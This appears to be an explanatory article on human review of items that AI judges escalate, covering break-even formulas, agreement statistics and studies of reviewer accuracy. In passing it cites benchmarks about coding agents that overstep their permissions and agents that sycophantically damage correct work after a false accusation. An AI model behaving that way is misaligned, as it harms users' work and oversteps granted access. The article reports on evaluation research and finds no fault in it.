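# How reliable are human reviewers on the cases AI judges escalate to them?

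## What happens when an AI judge hands a case to a person

An AI judge is a model, usually a large language model, that labels, scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater. Developers use AI judges to grade chatbot answers, check factual claims and pick the better of two responses, mostly because people are too slow and too expensive to read everything. Judges also make mistakes, so a common safeguard is to keep the judge's label where its confidence is high and pass the remaining items to people, which is called escalation. The escalation rate is the share of all items passed to people.

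Human review takes time and money, and it improves the labels only if reviewers are more accurate than the judge would have been on the same items. Reviewers' overall accuracy is weak evidence of this, because the pipeline escalates items that are hard, at least for the judge, rather than a random sample.

### One item, from verdict to final label

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) gives the example of a shop's chatbot that tells a customer "we ship to that address in three days". Suppose an AI judge labels this answer "correct" with a confidence of 0.62. That is below the operator's threshold of 0.8, so the case goes to a human reviewer. The reviewer checks the shop's delivery policy, finds that the address is outside the three-day zone and enters "incorrect", which becomes the pipeline's final label. If the judge's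 confidence had been 0.93, its wrong verdict would have become the final label without human review.

The judge's confidence can be measured in several ways. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested the probability that the model assigns to its chosen label and the confidence it states when asked for a number. Both overestimated how often people would agree with the judge. The paper's own method prompts the model several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averages the results, so confidence drops when the simulated annotators disagree.

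Raising the threshold makes the judge more accurate on the items it keeps but leaves more for people to review. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) tests Jev, a judge model that returns a decision and label probabilities without a written rationale. On an answer-verification task, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.95 increased accuracy on the kept items from 94.90% to 99.18%, but the judge kept only 28% of items. On a response-rating task, the same change increased accuracy from 46.89% to 69.27%, and the judge kept 1.72% of items. If people reviewed the rest, they would handle 72% of items in the first task and 98% in the second.

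Some pipelines test the judge on a sample with known labels, then choose a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate below a set limit on the items the judge doesn't escalate. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, do this for factual questions. If the judge is unsure, it searches the web, and if it is still unsure, it flags the item for human review. They note in a footnote that they did not implement the human review. Jung and colleagues escalate to stronger models instead of people, as does *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026). The guarantees therefore cover the labels that AI judges produce and are not evidence of how a person would handle the escalated items.

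Two common triggers for escalation are low confidence and disagreement between labels, where two AI judges return different verdicts or a judge contradicts a person's earlier label. Low confidence is easy to check, but it misses the judge's confident mistakes. Confidence is often miscalibrated, so a judge that reports 90% confidence is not right 90% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that checking mainly low-confidence outputs can under-represent the errors among confident ones. The share of errors made with high confidence varies by model. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, 12–21% of Jev's errors on preference judgments had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 25–41% of the errors of OpenAI's GPT-6. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) therefore requires a well-calibrated AI rater for dividing work by confidence.

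Disagreement between labels can expose a confident mistake, but finding it requires a second label for every item, and errors that both labels share go undetected. A disagreement also doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. In the system that Luo and Gao describe, some disagreements lead to a corrected label, others to a change in the judge or a rewrite of the labelling guideline.

Whatever triggers the escalation, people who plan human review tend to assume that reviewers are as accurate on escalated cases as on ordinary ones, and that they behave as they would if no AI were involved.

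There are reasons to doubt the claim about accuracy. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. A novel item is unlike anything in the model's training data, and a person with the right experience may find it easy. A person may also do well when an item is ambiguous only because the model is too simple for the task. But when the available information doesn't settle the answer, people will probably disagree too. In the delivery example, the job is simple for a reviewer who has the shop's policy open, but a reviewer who sees only what the judge saw has to guess.

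Fewer studies have tested whether people judge cases the same way when an AI hands them over as when they work alone. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) found that most earlier work assumed they do, and tested this by varying what people learned about the AI's decision to hand over a case.

### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is the share of labels that match a reference label, which researchers treat as correct. These reference labels come from very different sources. Jung and colleagues use the majority vote of human annotators where they have several votes per item. Badshah and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer from a question-answering dataset. For the wildlife photographs that Bondi and colleagues use, the reference is a consensus of volunteers, so the consensus is 100% accurate by construction, and a reviewer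 who correctly disagrees with it counts as wrong.

Agreement is the share of items on which raters give the same label, and it needs no reference. Its weakness is that raters can agree a great deal by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write tools to find flaws in software, compared its AI judge with the majority vote of three people on one set of 100 items. Both labeled 21 items "yes" and 74 "no", so observed agreement was 95%. The judge alone labeled three items "yes", and the people alone labeled two "yes". In total, the judge labeled 24 items "yes" and the people 23, so labels assigned at random at those rates would match on 0.24 × 0.23 + 0.76 × 0.77, or about 64% of items. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.86.

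Kappa can be much lower even when raw agreement is only slightly lower. For *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of AI agents that damage correct work after a false accusation, two reviewers checked the test tasks and agreed on 93.2% of release decisions, with a kappa of 0.64. These two figures imply that the reviewers would have agreed on about 81% of decisions by chance alone. Chance agreement is this high when raters give most items the same label.

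Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two raters, missing labels, and graded scales, where a 4 and a 5 count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. For the 100 items above, alpha is also 0.86. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Neither measure shows whether anyone is right. Two reviewers who have not read the shop's policy might both wrongly mark the delivery answer correct because three days sounds plausible. Luo and Gao write that "Agreement is not fidelity". They also describe the reverse case, in which consistency can fall while the labels get better, because raters stop marking nearly everything negative and start to find real positives. They therefore measure both people and judges against an independently audited reference.

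Low agreement between reviewers on escalated items limits how accurate they can be. When two people give different answers to a yes-or-no item that has a correct answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they differ on 20% of items, their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. High agreement, however, does not guarantee any minimum accuracy.

### What the reviewer sees first

Anchoring happens when a value someone sees first pulls their later judgment toward it. For example, a reviewer scoring essays from 1 to 10 might give an essay a 5 if the screen already shows a 3, but give the same essay a 7 if it shows an 8. This happens whether the first number came from a model, a colleague or a dice roll.

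Automation bias is the habit of following an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. In the delivery example, the reviewer would otherwise have opened the policy, but sees the judge's verdict, "correct", and clicks to confirm. This differs from anchoring, in which the reviewer still checks the case but their answer shifts toward the judge's. Hiding that a score came from an AI might therefore weaken automation bias, but the score would still act as an anchor.

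Researchers do not always distinguish between these terms. Bondi and colleagues use "anchoring bias" for excessive reliance on AI predictions, which is automation bias in the sense used here. They also cite evidence that people can come to distrust an AI after seeing it make mistakes, so showing a reviewer the AI's verdict can make them either more or less likely to agree with it.

In blind review, the person labels the case before seeing the AI judge's verdict, so they cannot copy it. But a good verdict, or the reasoning attached to it, might have pointed them to the right evidence. Even in blind review, some systems tell reviewers that the AI was unsure, and reviewers whose queue contains only escalated items may work this out themselves.

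When two labels conflict, another reviewer, called an adjudicator, can resolve the disagreement. An adjudicator usually sees both labels, so automation bias can return if one is marked as an AI's. Some projects don't use an adjudicator. *CheckerBench* took the majority of three human votes, which were split on 57 of 600 items. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, the reviewers had the disputed tasks revised, then rechecked them together.

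### From rejecting to deferring

The idea of a classifier that declines to answer is much older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives an optimum rule for rejecting items and describes how errors fall as rejections rise. The rule is to reject an item when the probability of its most likely label is below a set threshold. Machines that read hand-printed forms later used the same principle and sent ambiguous characters to a person at a keyboard.

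Rejection in this tradition carries a fixed penalty, no matter who reviews the item. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued that the penalty should depend on the reviewer, and called their approach learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects skin cancer but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A rejection rule would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less reliable on them, the model should keep them despite its uncertainty.

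Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the ideal rule for a system that tries to make as few errors as possible. For an item x, the system should defer when

max P(label is correct | x) ≤ P(expert is correct | x),

where the left side is the probability of the model's best label. An ordinary confidence threshold replaces the right side with a single number for all items. In effect it treats the person as equally accurate everywhere, which is the assumption about accuracy written into the mathematics.

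Learning to defer drops that assumption, but its experiments mostly did not use live reviewers. Madras and colleagues trained a second classifier to stand in for the human reviewer, gave it extra information, and in one scenario flipped 30% of its answers for part of the population to imitate inconsistency. Mozannar and Sontag simulated experts who classified some categories of image perfectly and guessed on the rest. They also drew "expert" answers from CIFAR10H, a dataset with about fifty stored crowdworker labels for each image. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) reports that most researchers add artificial errors to existing datasets because large public datasets with several real experts are scarce. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) still uses stored CIFAR10H labels for its test with human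 annotators.

One advantage of stored labels over invented ones is that they reflect which images people found hard. But they don't show how the same people would have answered with an AI's verdict on the screen, or after a morning of only hard cases. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) object that existing methods treat human performance as constant. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical load is 50. Their own experiments model fatigue, but they still simulate the human reviewers.

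Evidence about real reviewers has to come from experiments and working systems that involve people, and three questions apply to each. How accurate are people on the escalated items, rather than on the full set? How does seeing the judge's verdict affect their labels? Are the final labels more accurate than the judge's own, or even more accurate than either the judge or the people could produce alone, which is called complementarity?

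## When human review makes the final labels more accurate

A short formula shows how much accuracy a pipeline gains or loses when people label the escalated items.

### The basic formula

Let e be the escalation rate and k the judge's accuracy on kept items. On escalated items, let j be the judge's accuracy and h the reviewers' accuracy. Without review, the accuracy of the final labels is

(1 − e)k + ej.

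With review, h takes the place of j:

(1 − e)k + eh.

Subtracting the first from the second gives

change in final accuracy = e(h − j).

Human review makes the final labels more accurate if the reviewers' accuracy on escalated items (h) is greater than the judge's accuracy on the same items (j), and less accurate if it is smaller. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove this break-even condition in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. The judge's accuracy on the items it keeps cancels out. The reviewers' accuracy on average items isn't in the formula, though it may be the only figure an operator has.

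Another way to write the bracket starts from what can happen to a single escalated item. If the judge and the reviewer are both right or both wrong, review makes no difference to accuracy. That leaves corrections, where the judge is wrong and the reviewer is right, and introduced errors, where the judge is right and the reviewer is wrong. So

h − j = (corrections − introduced errors) / escalated items.

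In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write the accuracy of a combined human-AI system in this form. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to systems that pass queries from one language model to another.

Counting corrections and introduced errors separately can show differences between reviewers who have the same h. Suppose a judge escalates 150 items and is wrong on 60 of them. One reviewer corrects 20 of the 60 and introduces 5 errors among the other 90. A second reviewer corrects 50 and introduces 35. Both end up with 105 correct labels (70%), 15 more than the judge. But the first reviewer rarely disagrees with the judge and may be copying it, in which case blind review might help. The second corrects most of the judge's mistakes but also overturns more than a third of its correct labels, which looks more like a problem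 with the guideline or the evidence on the screen.

In the formula, h is reviewers' accuracy under their actual working conditions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that even an informative AI recommendation can make a person's decisions worse, because the person may treat it as independent evidence when it rests partly on facts they have already taken into account. An accuracy figure from blind review may therefore be wrong for a pipeline that shows reviewers the judge's verdict.

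### A pipeline with 1,000 items

Suppose an AI judge labels 850 of 1,000 items itself and gets 782 (92%) right. It escalates the other 150, of which it would have labeled 90 (60%) correctly. Without review, 872 of the 1,000 labels (87.2%) would be correct. The table shows the results when people label the 150 escalated items instead.

| Reviewers' accuracy on escalated items | Correct labels among the 150 | Final accuracy | Change, in percentage points |
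|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 93.2% | +6.0 |
| 85% | 127.5 | 90.95% | +3.75 |
| 70% | 105 | 88.7% | +1.5 |
| 60% | 90 | 87.2% | 0 |
| 55% | 82.5 | 86.45% | −0.75 |

Reviewers can make the final labels more accurate even if they are less accurate than the judge overall. This judge is right on 87.2% of the 1,000 items. If reviewers who are right on 80% of items of every kind label the escalated ones, final accuracy rises to 90.2%. But if a reviewer is right on 90% of all the items and only 55% of the escalated ones, keeping the judge's labels would give higher final accuracy.

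Yu and colleagues tested the break-even condition in a simulation. Their classifier uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C on a given day, a temperature that can harm salmon. It is right on 92.7% of test days. Their policy escalates 44% of days, and the classifier is right on 93.05% of those, so a reviewer has to be more accurate than that to improve the final labels. The formula predicts that overall accuracy will fall by about 1.3 percentage points with a reviewer who is 90% accurate and rise by about 0.9 with one who is 95% accurate. The simulated results were very close to these predictions, at 91.3% and 93.6%. However, the simulated reviewer made random errors at the same rate on every escalated day, so the test confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence of how people perform. Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment provides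 a check with real raters.

The classifier was slightly more accurate on the days it escalated because the policy minimizes the total penalty, which Yu and colleagues set at 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. With a perfect reviewer, escalating a "safe" prediction lowers the expected penalty if there is more than a 1% chance that the prediction is wrong, while the threshold for a "warm" prediction is 33%. Reviewers therefore receive many days on which the classifier was almost certainly right, and they can introduce an error on each one.

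Unequal costs can also make review worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy. With a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time, accuracy in the simulation fell to 84.2%, but the average cost per day was 1.56, compared with about 2.6 for the classifier alone. This is a weak argument for using poor reviewers, because an automatic threshold that took the same costs into account brought the average down to 0.60 without human review.

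### Errors that never reach a reviewer

In the 1,000-item example, perfect reviewers would raise the final accuracy to only 93.2%. The judge makes 128 errors, and reviewers never see 68 of them because they are among the 850 items it doesn't escalate. Review can therefore add at most e(1 − j) to the accuracy, which is the share of all items that the judge escalates and gets wrong.

Human review can improve accuracy much less when the judge escalates very few cases. The wildlife classifier of Bondi and colleagues deferred about 1,300 of roughly 150,000 test photographs. It labeled 57.7% of these correctly, compared with 97.8% of the photographs it kept. Perfect review would have corrected about 550 errors and left about 3,300, raising accuracy from roughly 97.5% to 97.8%. The researchers chose this low rate to save time. They estimated that people would need at most three hours a month to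 review the deferred photographs, compared with 302 hours to review every photograph.

Some planning tools assume that human reviewers make no mistakes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes this assumption to isolate the effects of the threshold and the review budget. The accuracy figures from such a model are upper limits. With real reviewers, accuracy could be anywhere below them, even lower than that of the judge alone.

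An operator can raise the ceiling by escalating more items, but the judge is usually more accurate on the items that a higher threshold adds. Suppose the operator escalates another 150 items, on which the judge is right 80% of the time. Reviewers who are 70% accurate on both batches gain 15 correct labels on the first and lose 15 on the second, so the pipeline is no more accurate than it would be without review, even though the operator has paid for 300 reviews. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that if a pipeline always escalates the cases with the largest expected saving first, each additional review saves no more than the one before, and the saving may eventually become a loss.

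Escalating different items can raise accuracy more than finding better reviewers. Suppose people can correct 90 of the judge's 128 errors. If the pipeline escalated exactly those 90 items, final accuracy would be 96.2%, higher than if perfect reviewers checked the 150 low-confidence items. No real pipeline can select items this well, but Shi and colleagues use this kind of ideal selection to measure the largest possible gain. They show that it beats the more accurate of the person and the AI by the share of items that only the person gets right or the share that only the AI gets right, whichever is smaller. If either share is close to zero, combining the two can hardly beat using the better one for everything.

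The judge's confident errors are the hardest to select for human review, and Shi and colleagues argue that researchers should test new forms of AI assistance especially on these errors. The simplest way for an operator to estimate how many there are is to have people check a random sample of the items the judge did not escalate.

### When people and the judge find the same items hard

So far we have taken h as given, but it might be lower than a reviewer's usual accuracy. For example, suppose people correctly label 95% of 800 easy items and 65% of 200 hard ones. Their accuracy over all 1,000 items is 89%.

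Now suppose the judge tends to be unsure about the same items and escalates 5% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Reviewers receive 40 easy items and 120 hard ones. They get 38 of the easy ones and 78 of the hard ones right, or 116 out of 160 (72.5%).

Agreement between reviewers also falls. If the question is yes-or-no and two reviewers work separately, they give the same label when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, for easy items and 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, for hard items. The agreement rates in the table are averages of these probabilities over each set. The kappa values are based on a chance agreement of 50%, which assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common.

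| | All items | Escalated items |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard items | 20% | 75% |
| Human accuracy | 89% | 72.5% |
| Agreement between two reviewers | 83% | 63.5% |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.27 |

Only the mix of easy and hard items has changed. The reviewers are no more tired or careless than before, and they get the same proportion of each kind right.

An operator who plans with the 89% figure will overestimate the gain from human review. If the judge is right on 60% of the escalated items, the formula with h = 89% gives a gain of 4.6 percentage points, but the real gain is 2.0. If the judge is right on 75% of them, the formula gives a gain of 2.2 points, but accuracy actually falls by 0.4 points.

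The drop depends on how much the items the judge is unsure about overlap with the items people find hard. If the two are unrelated, the judge escalates 16% of both the easy and the hard items, which is 128 easy items and 32 hard ones. The escalated set is then 20% hard, the same as the full set, so human accuracy is again 89%, with agreement at 83% and kappa at 0.67. Reviewers could do better than usual if they have information that the judge lacks, such as the shop's delivery policy. Researchers can measure the overlap for real judges by collecting several human labels for each item the judges are unsure about.

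*Is Escalation Worth It?* derives a formula with a similar implication. The formula gives the average advantage of escalating the items with the lowest confidence scores over escalating the same number at random. This advantage depends on how well the scores separate the first model's right answers from its wrong ones, minus how well they do the same for whoever answers next. Each term is weighted by how much correctness varies. If low scores mostly mark items that are hard for everyone, the scores are therefore less useful than their success at predicting the first model's errors would suggest.

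Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, use a more extreme version of the model, in which annotators always agree on easy items and flip a coin on hard ones. As partial support, they report that annotators who had marked metaphors in a text withdrew some of their own markings when they looked again four to eight weeks later. In their model, kappa is approximately the proportion of easy items if the classes are equally common among both easy and hard items. With the proportions used here, kappa would fall from 0.80 on the full set to 0.25 on the escalated set. Real items don't fall neatly into two types, and they accept that there may be several degrees of hardness and that people also make random errors on easy items.

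The two-type model also overstates how well agreement indicates accuracy. It assumes that reviewers err independently once the type of item is known, so low agreement goes with low accuracy. Real reviewers can share a mistake and so agree on a wrong label. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) measured agreement among crowdworkers who labeled biomedical text and compared it with a separate difficulty score, based on how well the workers' labels matched a predictive model's. The correlations were only 0.30 to 0.34.

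### Class frequencies and kappa

The fall in kappa from 0.67 to 0.27 reflects difficulty alone, because both sets contain equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items. Escalation often changes the class frequencies too, which changes kappa even if the reviewers label just as well.

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that three common deferral methods send people a disproportionate number of items from rare classes. In their chest X-ray dataset, the rarer class makes up 3.21% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. When the researchers made one type of galaxy rare in the training data for another test, its share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% under two of the three methods.

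de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, show how much class frequencies matter with an example modeled on a study of rheumatoid arthritis. Two rheumatologists look at 46 pairs of X-rays and decide whether joint damage has progressed. They agree on 38 pairs, or 82.6%. If they see progression in 80% of the pairs, they would agree on 68.5% by chance, and kappa is 0.45. If they see it in 37%, chance agreement is 53.3%, and kappa is 0.63. The number of disagreements is the same in both cases.

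Kappa depends on how common each label is as well as on how accurate the reviewers are. Two reviewers who are each right on 90% of items, whatever the class or difficulty, agree on 82% of them. If 10% of the items in the full set are "yes", each reviewer answers "yes" 18% of the time, chance agreement is about 70%, and kappa is 0.39. If the judge escalates a set that is half "yes" and half "no", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. Someone comparing the two kappas might conclude that reviewers are more reliable on escalated items, although their accuracy is the same on both sets. A real decline in accuracy can also be missed. If reviewers were only 80% accurate on the escalated set, kappa there would be 0.36, close to its value on the full set, even though they would make about twice as many errors per item. Krippendorff's alpha has the same weakness because it also calculates chance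 disagreement from the frequency of each label.

In extreme cases, kappa is close to zero while raters agree on most items. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they randomized individuals or communities. Nearly all the trials randomized individuals, and observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, reports a similar pattern between AI judges and people. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on violations that involve reading files, but −0.02 on agents using up too many resources. The paper attributes the low value mainly to the rarity of such cases. Raters with a low kappa of this kind may still be bad at spotting the rare class. If there are only a few positive items and the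 raters disagree on most of them, high raw agreement is just as misleading.

de Vet and colleagues recommend calculating agreement for each class separately. If both raters say "yes" on a items and they disagree on d items, then

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + d),

and negative agreement uses the items on which both say "no". In the example with 80% progression, the rheumatologists' agreement is 89.2% for progression and 55.6% for no progression, so the weakness is plain. These figures also depend on class frequencies, but they make it clear which label causes the trouble. Zec and colleagues prefer a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement never exceeds 50%. Either is more informative than kappa alone, though an operator who wants to compare escalated items with the full set still needs the raw agreement and the number of items in each class.

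How common each class is can affect how accurately people label. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or not smooth, without feedback. One group saw an even mix and was right 75% of the time. The two groups that saw 90% of one type were right 65% and 66% of the time, although the images came from the same two pools. The lower scores came from errors on the common class. For example, people who saw mostly smooth galaxies identified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% in the balanced group. This may be because people expect a mixture of answers and start to doubt themselves after giving the same one many times in a row. In an exploratory analysis of the two unbalanced groups, the longer the run of identical answers, the more likely people were to be wrong when they switched. The main result conflicts with the two-type model's assumption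 that a person's accuracy on an item doesn't depend on what else is in the queue.

### Adding more reviewers

If one reviewer isn't accurate enough, an operator can ask three and take the majority. If each is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ for all three being right, plus 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 for exactly two). In the 1,000-item example, using three reviewers instead of one raises final accuracy from 88.7% to about 90.0% and requires 300 additional judgments.

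This assumes that every item is equally hard. Suppose instead that reviewers are 90% accurate on half the escalated items and 50% accurate on the rest, which still averages 70%. A majority of three is right 97.2% of the time on the first half, but only 50% of the time on the second, because each vote there is no better than chance. The average is 73.6%, so the two extra reviewers add 3.6 percentage points on the escalated items instead of 8.4. Five reviewers reach 74.6%, and no number of reviewers can exceed 75%. If reviewers were 70% accurate on every item, five would reach 83.7%, and a large enough panel would be right almost every time.

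Majority voting lowers accuracy on items that mislead most people. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time. Reviewers who read the same ambiguous guideline or see the same AI verdict will also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second or third vote adds less than it would if their errors were independent.

Extra votes also help identify which labels to trust. In Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's model, annotators label 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, and their labels on the hard items are coin flips. Two annotators agree by luck on about 100 of the hard items, so about 11% of the labels they agree on are noise. If three annotators must all agree, they do so by luck on about 50 items, or 6% of the agreed labels. With five annotators, the share is about 1.5%. The items they still disagree on remain unsettled, and these may be a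 large part of the queue in an escalation pipeline.

Comparisons between review methods can be misleading when one method collects more votes per question. Shi and colleagues collected about three ratings per question from people who had AI assistance. For one set of factual questions, the unassisted group accidentally included older ratings, which raised its average to more than seven per question. The study scored the majority answer, so the extra votes made the unassisted group look more accurate and reversed the apparent effect of assistance. Shi and colleagues removed the older ratings before their final analysis.

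## How far people agree on items AI judges are unsure about

To check whether people and AI judges have trouble with the same items, researchers can let a judge choose which items to skip, have several people label both the skipped and the answered items, and compare how often those people agree with each other on each group.

### Pairs of chatbot answers

Jung and colleagues did this with 600 examples from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real user questions, each with answers from two models. Their system runs up to three judge models, starting with the cheapest, and gives no verdict on a pair of answers if none is confident enough. The researchers recruited 21 annotators with a bachelor's degree who had passed a test on the guidelines. Three to five annotators chose the better answer in each pair.

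On average, 90.2% of annotators agreed with the majority on pairs the judges answered, compared with 81.5% on pairs they left unanswered. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 10⁻⁸). The relative length of the two answers and their overlap in wording did not differ significantly between the two groups of pairs, so these surface features probably don't explain which pairs the judges left unanswered.

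The drop looks small partly because the majority share is high even when people vote at random. When three people choose between two answers, at least two always agree. If they choose at random, they are unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average majority share is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3, or 0.75. With four or five people it is about 0.69. We can rescale each figure so that random voting is 0 and unanimity is 1, using the formula for kappa with the share under random voting in place of chance agreement.

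| | Pairs the judges answered | Pairs they left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Average majority share | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Rescaled, if each pair had three annotators | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Rescaled, if each pair had five annotators | 0.69 | 0.41 |

The number of annotators varied, so the true values probably lie between the two rescaled rows. That puts agreement beyond chance on the unanswered pairs at only about 40% to 60% of its level on the answered pairs. If each pair had three annotators, the majority shares would imply that any two annotators agreed on 80% of the answered pairs and 63% of the unanswered ones.

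The drop may differ in other pipelines. Jung and colleagues designed their confidence measure to imitate disagreement among annotators, and an ordinary confidence score may predict that disagreement less well. They also set a demanding target of 90% agreement with people. In a related test with that target, the judges answered only 32% of pairs when comparing responses from models they had not been calibrated on. The unanswered group may therefore contain much of the data, and a pipeline that escalates only its most doubtful items might send people a more contested set.

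### Judges on items that divide people

Other researchers first group items by how much human labelers disagree, then look at what the models do in each group.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduces a dataset called UPHELD. Professional scriptwriters wrote conversations, models proposed replies at each turn, and five people compared each proposed reply with the writer's own. All five gave the same rating on about a quarter of the items. An AI judge with a five-point scale matched the most common human rating on 63% of these unanimous items, 38% of items where three or four people agreed, and 34% of items where only two did. For a judge that answered yes or no, the figures were 93%, 80% and about 76%.

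People are also unreliable on the most contested items. If no more than two of five annotators give an item the same rating, at most two of the ten possible pairs match. A second reviewer would therefore repeat the first reviewer's rating at most 20% of the time, although some mismatches are between neighboring ratings such as 3 and 4.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses items from software engineering. On one benchmark, six people rated 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to code changes. They gave each message two scores from 0 to 4, one for how well it describes what changed and one for how well it explains why. The table groups the messages by the gap between the highest and lowest rating. Agreement is given as Krippendorff's alpha, and the last two columns compare one rater's scores, or GPT-4's, with the median of a panel.

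| Ratings | Share of messages | Agreement among the six raters | One rater with the median of the others | GPT-4 with the median of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What changed** | | | | |
| All the same | 8.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| One point apart | 46.5% | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Two or more points apart | 45% | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| **Why it changed** | | | | |
| All the same | 21% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
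| One point apart | 29% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Two or more points apart | 50% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Nearly half the messages are in the most contested groups. Agreement on the other two benchmarks varies widely. Three people rated each of 1,163 code summaries, and all three gave different scores on only 3% to 12% of them, depending on the quality being rated and the programming language. Nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code, and their overall alpha was just 0.23.

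The low alphas in the contested groups are partly a result of the method, because the researchers put messages in those groups when their ratings were far apart. Some of those messages are ambiguous, and others received one careless score. The perfect agreement in the top groups is also partly a result of the method. When the researchers formed the groups from five raters and tested the sixth, agreement on unanimous messages fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why".

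This selection effect can also make a newcomer look better than the original raters. On the most contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the panel's median much better than the human raters did, leading by 0.43 in alpha on how adequately a summary covers the code. When He and colleagues gave a human rater the judge's role and selected summaries on which the other two raters disagreed, that person had a similar lead, 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, without being more skilled than the others. Likewise, if a pipeline calls in an adjudicator whenever two reviewers disagree, the adjudicator may seem more reliable than the reviewers simply because of how the items were selected.

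For contested commit messages, it isn't clear that one person's rating is better than an AI judge's. On "why", a single rater's agreement with the rest of the panel was 0.57, and three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored between 0.50 and 0.56. On "what", the person scored 0.34 and the models between 0.18 and 0.35. He et al. recommend keeping human review for contested items, but these figures support using a panel more than a single reviewer. The models were furthest behind people on many of the items that people agreed about, and a pipeline that escalates contested items would leave those items with the judge.

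### When models disagree with each other

Disagreement between models is the other common trigger for escalation. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested whether it occurs on the same texts as disagreement between people. They took yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text is about fiscal policy or uses moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts at random for each. The three researchers, all PhD students, independently labeled every text, and 13 language models followed the same written instructions.

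If p is the share of models that answer "yes" to a text, their measure of disagreement is

2p(1 − p),

which is the chance that two randomly drawn models give different answers, if the same model can be drawn twice. In the seven tasks where the human coders were more consistent, this averaged 0.075 on texts they all labeled the same way and 0.250 on texts that split them. In the other seven tasks it rose from 0.085 to 0.239. The models therefore disagreed about three times as often on texts that divided the coders. But even on those texts, two models would agree about 75% of the time, so many texts that divide people would not trigger an escalation.

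An operator needs to know how much people disagree on texts that divide the models. For each task, Nakamura and colleagues selected the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least, and had 165 crowdworkers in the United States label them. Two workers were 14 percentage points more likely to give different labels on the texts that divided the models. This is good evidence that people disagree more on items that divide the models, although comparing the two extremes makes the relationship look stronger than it would be across all 100 texts.

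### Weak correlations for individual items

Studies that correlate the two kinds of uncertainty item by item have found a much weaker relationship. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared how widely a judge spreads its probability over the possible ratings with how widely human ratings are spread. A judge that gives 50% to a score of 3 and 50% to a score of 8 has a wide spread, while one that gives 95% to a score of 7 has a narrow one. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two measures put items in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

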